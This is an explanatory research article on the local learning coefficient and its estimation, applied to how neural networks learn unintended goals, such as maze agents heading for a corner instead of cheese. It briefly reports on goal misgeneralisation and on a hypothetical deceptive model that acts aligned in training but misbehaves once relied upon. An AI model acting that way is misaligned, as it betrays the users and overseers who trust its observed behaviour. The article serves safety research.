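# What local learning coefficient estimates can reveal about the goals neural networks learn

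## Learned goals and the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how complex a trained neural network's solution is, with lower values meaning simpler solutions. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network does well on a collection of examples. The LLC describes how quickly the range of nearby weights that perform almost as well shrinks as the standard for "almost as well" gets stricter. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students have developed since about 2001. Researchers estimate the LLC by using random noise to move the weights and measuring how much performance drops. In 2026, some researchers did this for maze agents whose unintended goal they already knew.

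λ is of interest for AI safety because ordinary testing can miss differences between networks. Two networks can do equally well on their training examples, and on new examples of the same kind, yet act differently in situations that neither has met. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, traces the difference to the networks' internal mechanisms, which no held-out test from the training distribution can distinguish if they agree on that distribution. A second number, computed from the same training data but sensitive to how a network reaches its score, might provide some of the missing information. It is an open question whether λ is such a number and whether it can indicate which goal a network has learned.

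### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The standard examples come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used a video game in which a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The game generates a new maze each time and normally places the cheese at random. They trained an agent on a version where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent still navigated unfamiliar mazes competently, but it went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

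They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that a network stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one intended. The *learned objective*, or learned goal, is what the network's behaviour steers towards, including in situations absent from its training. Here it was the corner, which was also a *proxy goal*, meaning a goal that agrees with the intended one on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. An agent that bumped into walls whenever the maze looked unfamiliar would be failing in a more ordinary way, because its skills would not have carried over.

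Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation is based on behaviour, so it doesn't require a goal to be written down inside the network. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes: a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and a mixture of fixed policies that pursue nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment but its paths are more probable under the goal-directed explanation. In a small grid world, where the researchers could compute both probabilities, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position and 0.0674 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck once its starting point moved. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the games they had to propose a plausible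 proxy and check it by experiment.

Identifying the proxy can take some care. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, next to a wall. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, which fits both "move right" and "go to the wall". To distinguish the two, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The same training run had thus produced two proxies, "move right" in the part that chooses actions and "go to the wall" in the critic.

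In two other games, the proxy was a color or an object rather than a place. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it took the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of the keys were useless to it.

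More varied training can reduce goal misgeneralisation. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels reduced it greatly, but when the cheese's position in the maze varied within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for misgeneralisation: the training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They argue that which goal the agent learns also depends on the inductive biases of the network and its training algorithm, meaning which of several equally successful solutions training tends to find. They expected agents to learn the proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it uses simpler features. λ is one candidate for a measure of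 simplicity, which their paper doesn't provide.

### Loss, weights and singular models

Suppose a network has d weights, so that each complete setting w is a point in d-dimensional space. The *loss* L(w) measures how badly the network performs with that setting. In the basic theory, it is the average, over inputs and correct outputs from the training distribution, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct output. Statisticians call this the population loss. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the same average over the n training examples. For reinforcement-learning agents, researchers replace the loss with regret, which is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the expected return of the current policy. The loss forms a landscape over the space of weights, and training moves downhill in it.

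The loss at the end of training only partly determines what a network has learned. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network can reach a given loss by memorising its examples, which uses a relatively large fraction of its weights, or by finding a general rule that uses fewer. A measure of complexity should distinguish between these two solutions.

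Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters. This is justified for *regular* models, such as linear regression with independent predictors. In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different probability distributions, and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which means roughly that even a tiny change to the parameters in any direction changes the model's predictions. A model that breaks either condition is *singular*. Many of its parameter settings give the same function, so the loss has flat or degenerate directions at its minima.

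Neural networks violate both conditions. The common ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling the weights leading into it and halving the weights leading out leaves the network's function unchanged. If the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can take any value without affecting the function. The first kind of freedom is present almost everywhere in the landscape and is fairly uninteresting. The second depends on where the network sits in the landscape, so two trained networks with the same architecture can have different amounts of it.

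An obvious fix is to subtract the flat directions from the parameter count. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gives a case where this is correct. A model has ten weights, but its loss is a sum of eight squares, x₁² + … + x₈². The last two weights don't affect the loss, so the model behaves as if it had eight weights, and λ is 8/2 = 4. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) proves a less obvious case, in which λ at certain points of polynomial neural networks is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group.

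Subtracting the number of flat directions from the parameter count does not work in general. If a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u²v², then changing either weight alone from the origin leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. All the second derivatives are zero at the origin, so a count based on curvature gives two flat directions and no effective parameters. This is wrong because the loss is not constant near the origin. The zero-loss set is a cross made up of the two axes, and it has no single number of flat directions at its centre.

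### The coefficient as a rate of shrinkage

Singular learning theory measures volume instead. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's definition to the neighbourhood of a single solution. Start at a local minimum w\* of the loss and draw a ball around it small enough that no point inside has lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w\*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume behaves like

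V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is its *multiplicity*. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out, and multiplying the tolerance by a multiplies the volume by a^λ. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, leaving many nearby settings that do almost as well.

With one weight and loss w², the weights with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The second model also has just one weight, but its complexity is lower because its loss is flatter near the minimum.

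For the cross, u and v both run from −1 to 1, and the condition u²v² < ε is the same as |uv| < √ε, which describes a thin region around the two axes. Integrating over one quadrant gives an area of √ε + √ε·log(1/√ε), so the four quadrants together give 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε). For small ε the second term dominates. It contains ε to the power 1/2 and one factor of log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table compares this with an ordinary two-weight bowl. Its last column gives the share of the interval or square that lies within a tolerance of 0.0001.

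| Loss | Weights | Volume within ε | λ | m | Share at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 2√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w⁴ | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| u² + v² | 2 | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| u²v² | 2 | 4√ε + 2√ε·log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

The third row is a small example of the regular case. At any regular minimum with d parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose d half-axes all shrink in proportion to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 with multiplicity 1. How steeply the loss rises affects only the constant c. Every minimum of a regular model therefore has the same coefficient, and λ adds no information beyond the parameter count. In a singular model, λ can be anything up to d/2 and can differ from one solution to the next.

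For more complicated losses, mathematicians use a 1964 theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees a change of variables that turns the loss locally into a product of even powers, as in the fourth row. They then calculate λ from those powers and the factor by which the change of variables stretches volume. For the bowl, substituting u = r and v = rs turns u² + v² into r²(1 + s²) and brings in a stretching factor of r. Adding one to the power of r in the stretching factor and dividing by the power of r in the loss gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table. With several variables, λ is the smallest such ratio, and m is the number of variables that attain it. This calculation is feasible by hand only for small models, so larger models need an estimator.

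The definition can be read in terms of information. The number of bits needed to single out the low-loss region within the ball is −log₂ of the region's share of the ball's volume. When m = 1, each halving of the tolerance adds λ bits, which is five bits for a regular minimum with ten weights and a quarter of a bit for the w⁴ minimum.

The exponent, unlike the volume at a fixed tolerance, also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of units for the weights. Rewriting the model in terms of 2w instead of w multiplies every volume by a constant factor but leaves the exponent unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove that the exponent is unchanged under any smooth, invertible local change of variables that preserves the loss. Measures of flatness based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, lack this property because rescaling the weights can change them even when the network still computes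 the same function.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

The coefficient earns its place in statistics through a theorem about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability density φ(w) over weight settings, and reweights it according to how well each setting fits the n examples. The result is the posterior. Before normalisation, the posterior weight of a region of weights is the integral of e^(−nLₙ(w))·φ(w) over that region. The *free energy* F of the region is minus the logarithm of that integral, so lower free energy means that Bayesian learning favours the region. For a neighbourhood of a minimum w\*, and large n,

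F ≈ n·Lₙ(w\*) + λ·log n

with a further term −(m−1)·log log n when the multiplicity exceeds 1, and a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

A rough argument shows where the terms come from. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n receive exponentially little weight, so the integral is close to e^(−nLₙ(w\*)) times the volume of the settings within 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, that volume is about n^(−λ), times a power of log n if m is above 1. Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives the formula.

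The first term is the total misfit on the data and grows in proportion to n. The second is a penalty for complexity and grows only with log n. In a regular model the penalty is (d/2)·log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives an equivalent decomposition of the whole model's free energy, as the expected misfit under the posterior plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior. Urdshals and colleagues derive the same penalty from data compression. They construct a code that describes a fitted model and then the data, and show that it is longer than the ideal code by λ·log n to leading order.

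The calculations here ignore constants and multiplicities. If two regions have the same training loss and coefficients of 10 and 12, then with 1,000 examples the first gets 1,000², or a million, times the posterior weight of the second. *Patterning* (2026) likewise describes λ as determining which of several equal-loss algorithms the posterior favours. When the losses differ, the favoured region can change as the amount of data grows. If the simpler region has a coefficient lower by 5 and a loss higher by 0.001 per example, it has the lower free energy up to about 54,500 examples. Beyond that, the more accurate region has the lower free energy. Murfet describes Bayesian learning in singular models as a series of such jumps, each to a more complex solution that fits the data better.

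The theorem assumes that the loss is analytic (expressible locally as a convergent power series) and that the variance of log-likelihood ratios satisfies a certain condition. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data. They also note that the account of how λ affects which solutions a learner prefers is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent.

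λ is defined for a particular training distribution and a single trained setting of the weights, w\*, which the ball surrounds. The loss in V(ε) is an average over the situations that occur in training, so if a maze agent is trained with the cheese in the corner, mazes with the cheese elsewhere don't affect it. If the distribution changes, the loss landscape changes too, and the same weights can have a different coefficient.

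## How the coefficient is estimated from trained weights

Practical estimators draw weights from a distribution that favours low loss, and infer λ from how far the loss of those draws lies above the minimum. In principle, λ could be measured directly from its definition, by finding the volume V(ε) at several tolerances and taking the slope of log V against log ε, but in a network these volumes are too small to find. If λ is 100, tightening the tolerance tenfold shrinks the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, so random samples would practically never land in the smaller region.

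### From average loss to λ

Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w\*) be the excess loss of weights w over the trained weights w\*. Suppose a sampler draws weights from the ball around w\* with probability density proportional to e^(−nβK(w)). The factor nβ is the *inverse temperature*. When it is high, nearly all draws have very low excess loss, and when it is low, they spread over the ball.

The volume law determines how often each level of excess loss turns up. With multiplicity 1, V(t) is proportional to t^λ, so the volume of weights whose excess loss lies between t and t + dt is proportional to t^(λ−1) dt. The sampler gives each of those weights a density of e^(−nβt). The excess loss of a draw therefore follows a gamma distribution, with density proportional to t^(λ−1)·e^(−nβt), and its mean is

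E[K] = ∫ t^λ·e^(−nβt) dt / ∫ t^(λ−1)·e^(−nβt) dt = λ/(nβ)

Multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ gives λ. For a quadratic bowl with d weights, λ is d/2, or one half for each direction. Physicists know this result as the equipartition of energy.

The result is approximate at any finite nβ because the volume law holds only in the limit of small tolerances. It converges very slowly when the multiplicity is above 1. For the cross u²v² on the square from −1 to 1, λ is 1/2, but nβ·E[K] is close to 1/2 − 1/(log nβ + 1.96), which is 0.31 at nβ = 30, 0.39 at 1,000 and 0.44 at a million.

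A further complication is that nobody can compute the population loss L. The sampler has to use the training loss Lₙ, which differs from L by random error. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, dealt with this by raising the temperature. Near a minimum, the random error in nK is roughly of size √(nK). At β = 1, the ordinary Bayesian posterior, the draws lie where nK is about λ. Setting β = 1/log n moves them out to where nK is about λ·log n, and there the error is smaller in proportion. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a tempered posterior. Watanabe proved that the average training loss over it satisfies

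E[nLₙ(w)] = nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β + Uₙ·√(λ/(2β)) + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

where w₀ minimises the population loss and Uₙ is a random quantity with mean zero. The proof uses Hironaka's change of variables and ends in the same ratio of gamma integrals as above. If the model can represent the data distribution exactly, Uₙ has variance below 1. With a million examples and λ = 100, the term containing Uₙ then shifts an estimate of λ by a standard deviation of less than 2.

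Watanabe wanted the free energy of a whole model. His average estimates it from a single sampling run, because at β = 1/log n its leading terms match those of the free energy. Lau and colleagues use this match to estimate λ. They solve the free energy formula for λ, which gives (F − nLₙ(w\*))/log n, and replace F with the sampled average of nLₙ. Since 1/log n is β, the estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss above Lₙ(w\*).

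This substitution also replaces w₀ with the trained weights, which were fitted to the same n examples. Watanabe cautions against this in singular models, where the training losses at the two points can differ by much more than in regular ones. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they use the data twice, but saw no adverse effect in their experiments.

### Keeping the sampler near one solution

Watanabe's average runs over the whole parameter space, whereas the LLC concerns a single trained solution. A hard boundary around w\* would be awkward to sample within, so Lau and colleagues add a Gaussian pull towards w\*. The sampler then draws from the density

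p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w\*‖²)

where γ is the *localisation strength*, and the LLC estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w\*))

The pull affects where the draws fall, but its own energy isn't included in the average. The theory assumes a bounded region instead of a pull. Lau and colleagues show that their average tracks the free energy of the model with the pull included, but it is only a conjecture that this model's coefficient equals λ for suitable γ.

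With one weight and excess loss w², everything can be worked out by hand. The density is exp(−(nβ + γ/2)·w²), a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2nβ + γ). The average of w² is that variance, so

λ̂ = nβ/(2nβ + γ)

The true coefficient is 1/2. At nβ = 30, the estimate is 30/61 (about 0.49) when γ = 1 and 30/120 (0.25) when γ = 60. The table also includes three other one-weight losses at the same nβ.

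| Excess loss | True λ | λ̂ at γ = 1 | λ̂ at γ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.01·w² | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0 (flat) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row has the same λ as the first because steepness affects only the constant in the volume law, but their estimates differ. For a loss of c·w², the estimate is nβc/(2nβc + γ), which is near 1/2 when 2nβc is much larger than γ and near zero when it is much smaller. So λ̂ behaves somewhat like a count of the directions steeper than a threshold set by γ/(2nβ), with each direction adding 1/2. Raising nβ to 3,000 at γ = 1 brings the second row's estimate back to 0.49. A large γ can also exaggerate differences between solutions. The true coefficients of w² and w⁴ differ by a factor of 2, but at γ = 60 the estimates differ by a factor of 12.

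Perfectly flat directions add nothing to the estimate at any setting. Suppose the excess loss is u² and a second weight v has no influence on it. The density splits into a factor for u and a factor e^(−γv²/2) for v. The sampler draws v with variance 1/γ, but the average loss depends only on u, so λ̂ is the same as if v didn't exist. The same holds for any number of such weights. Without the pull from γ, however, v would drift indefinitely, and in a real network it could eventually reach a region where the loss landscape is different.

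### The sampling algorithm

For a network, the average has to come from a simulation. The usual choice is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It adds Gaussian noise to the mini-batch gradient steps of ordinary training. Write ℓ(w) for the average loss on the current mini-batch, h for the step size and ξₜ for a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. The update is

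wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (h/2)·[nβ·∇ℓ(wₜ) + γ·(wₜ − w\*)] + √h·ξₜ

The gradient term moves the weights downhill, the γ term moves them back towards w\*, and the noise pushes them in random directions. If the gradients were exact and h were very small, the weights would, over time, visit each region in proportion to its probability under p(w). The factor 1/2 on the drift and the square root on the noise balance the two at the right temperature.

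The full procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the reference loss Lₙ(w\*) on the training set, and start the sampler at w = w\*.
2. Draw a mini-batch, record its loss at the current weights, and compute the gradient.
3. Update the weights with the formula above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of steps. The sequence of weights is called a chain.
5. Discard the losses from the early part of the chain, known as the burn-in, when the weights are still moving away from w\*.
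6. Average the remaining losses, subtract the reference loss and multiply by nβ.
7. Run further chains from w\* with new random numbers, and average their estimates.

Implementations vary in the details. Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and cut it into consecutive batches, so the sampler goes through the whole set. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses the first mini-batch's loss at w\* as the reference instead of the loss on the full training set. For reinforcement-learning agents, researchers follow the same steps but replace the loss with regret.

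### What each setting does

The *step size* h trades speed against accuracy, and Lau and colleagues consider it the most important setting. In the one-weight example with loss w², nβ = 30, γ = 1 and exact gradients, the long-run estimate is 0.49/(1 − 61h/4). With h = 0.001 this is 0.50, and the chain reaches this value within about a hundred steps. With h = 0.03 the estimate is 0.91, because each step overshoots. Above h = 0.066 the overshoot grows from step to step and the estimate diverges. Steps that are too small make the estimate too low. With h = 0.00001, a chain of 200 steps barely leaves w\*, and the average over it gives about 0.03.

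The *inverse temperature* nβ determines how far above the trained network's loss the sampler explores, since the average excess loss is λ̂/(nβ). Watanabe's choice of β makes nβ equal to n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. An estimate of 100 then corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.0014. At nβ = 30, the same estimate would correspond to a rise of 3.3, which is more than the loss of a ten-class classifier that guesses uniformly (2.3). An estimate at low nβ therefore describes a much wider neighbourhood than the limit in the definition of λ, but sampling is faster because the largest stable step size is roughly proportional to 1/(nβ).

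Common software sets nβ quite low. Timaeus, a research organisation that works on singular learning theory, distributes a Python package for these estimates, *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*. An example call in its documentation uses nβ = 30, a step size of 0.001 and 4 chains of 200 draws. The default nβ in Timaeus' reference manual, *devinterp.slt package*, is computed from the batch size instead of the dataset size and is about 26 for batches of 128.

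The *localisation strength* γ sets how strongly the weights are pulled back towards w\*. In each direction where the loss is flat, this pull limits their spread to about 1/√γ. If γ is too small, the chain can escape to another solution, and the estimate can be negative if that solution has lower loss than w\*. If γ is too large, the pull hides the shape of the loss, as in the table's last column. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong.

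A small *batch size* makes the recorded losses noisier, though this averages out over a long chain. It also adds noise to the gradients, which moves the weights more than the intended temperature would. At step size h, the variance from gradient noise is proportional to h² per step, while the variance of the deliberately added noise is proportional to h, so smaller steps reduce the gradient noise's share.

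Increasing the *chain length* or the *number of chains* reduces random error, but only length can remove the bias from an unfinished burn-in. By the gamma distribution above, nβ·K has a standard deviation of √λ across draws. If λ = 100, averaging a hundred independent draws reduces the error to about 1. Consecutive SGLD draws are close together, so a chain needs many more than a hundred steps to reach that accuracy. Extra chains can run in parallel, and the spread of their estimates indicates the remaining random error. However, each chain needs its own burn-in. If they all stop too early, their estimates will be similarly low, and the spread won't reveal the bias.

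The following settings come from Lau and colleagues. Deep linear networks are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. ResNet18 is an image classifier, trained here on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10. The values of nβ are calculated as n/log n.

| Network | Step size | nβ | γ | Batch size | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 weights | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,700 | 1 | 500 | 10,000 |
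| Deep linear, about 100 million weights | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 72,000 | 1 | 500 | 50,000 |
| ResNet18 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,600 | 1 | 2,048 | 3,000 |

In all three cases they discarded the first 90% of the chain. The step sizes are thousands of times smaller than in the one-weight example, partly because nβ is larger and partly because a large network's loss is very steep in some directions. The right values depend on the network and the data, and choosing them without knowing the true λ is a separate calibration problem.

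### Preconditioned samplers

Plain SGLD uses one step size for all weights, although the loss may be far steeper in some than in others. For example, if the excess loss is 100u² + v², again with nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the steep weight u becomes unstable once the step size h exceeds about 0.0007. The weight v would remain stable with steps a hundred times larger, so a step size that is safe for u makes the sampler explore v about a hundred times more slowly than it could.

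A *preconditioned* sampler gives each weight its own step size. In the version of SGLD that borrows from the optimiser RMSProp, the sampler keeps a running average sᵢ of the squared gradient of each weight i and sets aᵢ = 1/(√sᵢ + a small constant). The update for that weight becomes

wᵢ ← wᵢ − (h/2)·aᵢ·[nβ·∂ℓ/∂wᵢ + γ·(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)] + √(h·aᵢ)·ξᵢ

The factor multiplies both the drift and the variance of the noise. If it stays constant, it only changes how fast the sampler moves along each axis and leaves the long-run distribution unchanged. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, write the same update with a general matrix in place of the individual factors. When the factors change as the weights move, exact sampling would require an extra correction term, which is small if the running averages change slowly.

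In the example, the typical gradient is proportional to the square root of the steepness, so dividing by the typical gradient reduces the hundredfold mismatch between u and v to about tenfold. RMSProp rescales each weight separately, so it can't correct the mismatch in a valley that runs diagonally, where two weights must change together to stay in the valley.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers and recommend the RMSProp version of SGLD. On deep linear networks, whose λ can be calculated exactly, it gave good estimates over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. A sampler modelled on Adam, another common optimiser, did about as well. They prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to recognise. When the step size is too large, the estimates jump to impossible values, orders of magnitude above d/2, or the computation breaks down. The Adam-like sampler gets worse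 gradually, which is harder to notice when the true λ is unknown.

### Estimating λ from the variance of the loss

The mean-loss estimator depends on the reference loss Lₙ(w\*). If w\* is not quite at a minimum, the reference is too high and λ̂ comes out too low. The gamma distribution offers a way around this, since its variance is λ/(nβ)². The variance of the loss among the draws is enough to recover λ:

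λ̂ = (nβ)²·Var[Lₙ(w)]

Imai (2019) proposed this estimator in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, using the algebraic geometry term for λ, and proved that it converges to λ as n grows, with β proportional to 1/log n. The estimator uses the fact that, for tempered posteriors, the derivative of E[nLₙ] with respect to β is minus the variance of nLₙ. This fact also appears in one of Watanabe's proofs. Since E[nLₙ] is approximately nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β, and nLₙ(w₀) does not depend on β, the derivative is approximately −λ/β². λ is therefore approximately β² times the variance. In physics, the same ratio of energy fluctuations to squared temperature gives a material's heat capacity, so Furman and Lau describe λ as a low-temperature specific heat.

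Watanabe had already found another way to eliminate the reference. He ran the sampler at two temperatures and divided the difference in E[nLₙ] by the difference in 1/β. Imai's formula is the limit as the two temperatures approach each other, and it needs only one run. Imai tested both formulas by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single one, a case where λ is 0.75. Over 1,000 simulations with 1,000 data points each, Imai's formula averaged 0.764 with a standard deviation of 0.139, and the two-temperature formula averaged 0.777 with almost the same spread. When Imai made the temperature gap ten times smaller, the standard deviation of the two-temperature estimate rose to 0.887, because the formula then divides a noisy difference by a very small number.

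The variance formula has drawbacks for networks. It needs about 2λ + 6 times as many independent draws as the mean estimator to reach the same random error, which follows from the fourth moment of the gamma distribution. That is 7.5 times as many for λ = 0.75, but 206 times as many for λ = 100. Mini-batch losses are also unsuitable as they stand, because differences between batches add to the variance. If losses vary across examples with a standard deviation of 1, batches of 100 at nβ = 30 add 30²/100 = 9 to the estimate. The sampler would have to evaluate each draw on the full dataset or on one large fixed sample. A strong pull also distorts the variance estimate more than it distorts the mean estimate. For the loss w² at nβ = 30, the variance formula gives 0.48 at γ = 1 and 0.125 at γ = 60.

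Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, also found Imai's estimates too variable and replaced the reference loss with a different quantity. They average the model's predictions over the ordinary posterior, at β = 1, and compute the training loss Tₙ of those averaged predictions. Their estimator is

λ̂ = (E[nLₙ(w)] − nTₙ)/log n

with the expectation taken at β = 1/log n. It works because nTₙ differs from nLₙ(w₀) by an amount that stays bounded as n grows, and dividing by log n makes that amount vanish in the limit. They fitted a mixture of two Poisson distributions to 750 data points from a single one, where λ is again 0.75. Their estimates averaged 0.758, against 0.754 for Imai's formula, with a quarter of the variance. The models in these experiments have only two or three parameters, and the samplers covered the whole posterior. To apply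 the method to one solution of a trained network, researchers would have to add the pull towards w\* to both sampling runs.

### What a run costs

An SGLD step takes about as much computation as a training step with the same batch size. The forward pass used to compute the gradient also produces the loss to record, so measuring the loss adds almost no computation. The whole estimate therefore takes about as much computation as a training run with as many steps as all the chains combined. The sampler also has to store w\* alongside the current weights, and the RMSProp version stores one more number per weight.

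The computation needed for an estimate depends on the settings. The library's example of 4 chains with 200 draws needs about 800 steps if it records every step and has no burn-in. One of Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 chains, with 3,000 steps on batches of 2,048, processes 6.1 million images. The training run, with 30,000 steps on batches of 512, processes 15.4 million, so a single estimate takes about 40% as much computation as training the network. They estimated λ every 1,000 training steps to follow it over time, and those 30 estimates together took about 12 times as much computation as the training.

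Older samplers would need far more computation at this scale because they compute each gradient on the full training set. With a million examples, each step would take 2,000 times as much computation as an SGLD step on a batch of 500. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with one such method on a small ReLU network, using datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates, and SGLD's speed advantage grew with dataset size.

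## The case that the coefficient bears on which goal is learned

Many researchers who estimate λ think it helps determine which solution a network learns, and therefore which goal it pursues. Several of them, including Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, work at Timaeus. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) state this view most fully in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that training data shape a network's internal structure, which decides how the network behaves in new situations. They then apply the free energy formula's trade-off between accuracy and complexity to alignment, suggesting that training might produce a simpler substitute if the behaviour developers want is complicated.

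### From training data to behaviour

Internal structure here means the algorithms and representations a network has learned. A language model might, for example, contain a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Training data often do not determine this structure. In a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves exactly like an aligned one during training but misbehaves once people rely on it.

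Data comes first in the argument because most alignment methods work by changing the data. Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it on people's preferences between responses. These methods influence the structure only indirectly. Hoogland also pointed out that training one architecture on two datasets produces quite different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations.

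Murfet, in the AXRP interview, adds that some patterns in data are deeper than others. Arithmetic, for example, explains many observations, and he expects training to fix such patterns more firmly in a network. Reasoning and planning may be patterns of this kind, while the behaviour that RLHF adds may be shallower. If so, a network could keep its skills but lose its good behaviour when circumstances change. Murfet takes this concern from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. He describes his own account of how the theory could address it as a motivating story that doesn't have much support yet.

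Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite related findings that deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations in their data first, that small language models learn word pairs before longer patterns, and that safety training is easy to undo. These findings concern the order in which networks learn things and how durable that learning is, so they don't by themselves show that λ matters.

λ enters the argument because it depends on structure, for instance on how many units a solution leaves unused. A maze agent that always heads for the corner has no need to locate the cheese, so it could do without the weights that a cheese-seeking agent uses for that purpose. The general hypothesis, which *Patterning* calls structural Bayesianism, is that the posterior around a trained network reflects the algorithms inside it.

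### The critical sample size

The free energy formula gives the conditions under which the simpler solution wins. Suppose its loss is higher than the complex solution's by δG and its coefficient is lower by δλ. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

F(simple) − F(complex) ≈ n·δG − δλ·log n

The simple solution has the lower free energy while the right-hand side is negative. The two are level at the *critical sample size* n\*, where

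n\*/log n\* = δλ/δG

Bayesian learning favours the complex solution once n exceeds n\*. The ratio n/log n is never below about 2.7 for n above 1, so if δλ is less than 2.7 times δG, Bayesian learning never favours the simple solution in this approximation.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning. Regret replaces loss, and n counts episodes instead of examples. To turn rewards into probabilities, the paper gives weights w a likelihood proportional to e^(−n·Gₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the regret of w from n recorded episodes. Earlier versions of the agent may have produced those episodes, so the estimate gives more weight to episodes that w would make more likely.

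This example uses δλ = 203 and δG = 0.05. The first number is the difference between Elliott and colleagues' average LLC estimates for two successive stages of a maze agent's training, 126 and 329. The second is invented and equals a twentieth of the largest return an episode can give. The ratio δλ/δG is then 4,060, and n\* is about 43,000 episodes. The table keeps δλ at 203 and varies the regret gap.

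| Excess regret δG | δλ/δG | Critical sample size n\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,060 | 43,000 |
| 0.005 | 40,600 | 536,000 |
| 0.0005 | 406,000 | 6.4 million |
| 0 | infinite | none |

The change is abrupt. In the first row, the posterior odds go from 99:1 in favour of the simple policy to 99:1 against it within about 200 episodes. Elliott and colleagues call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition and expect it to lead typically from a simple policy with high regret to a complex one with low regret.

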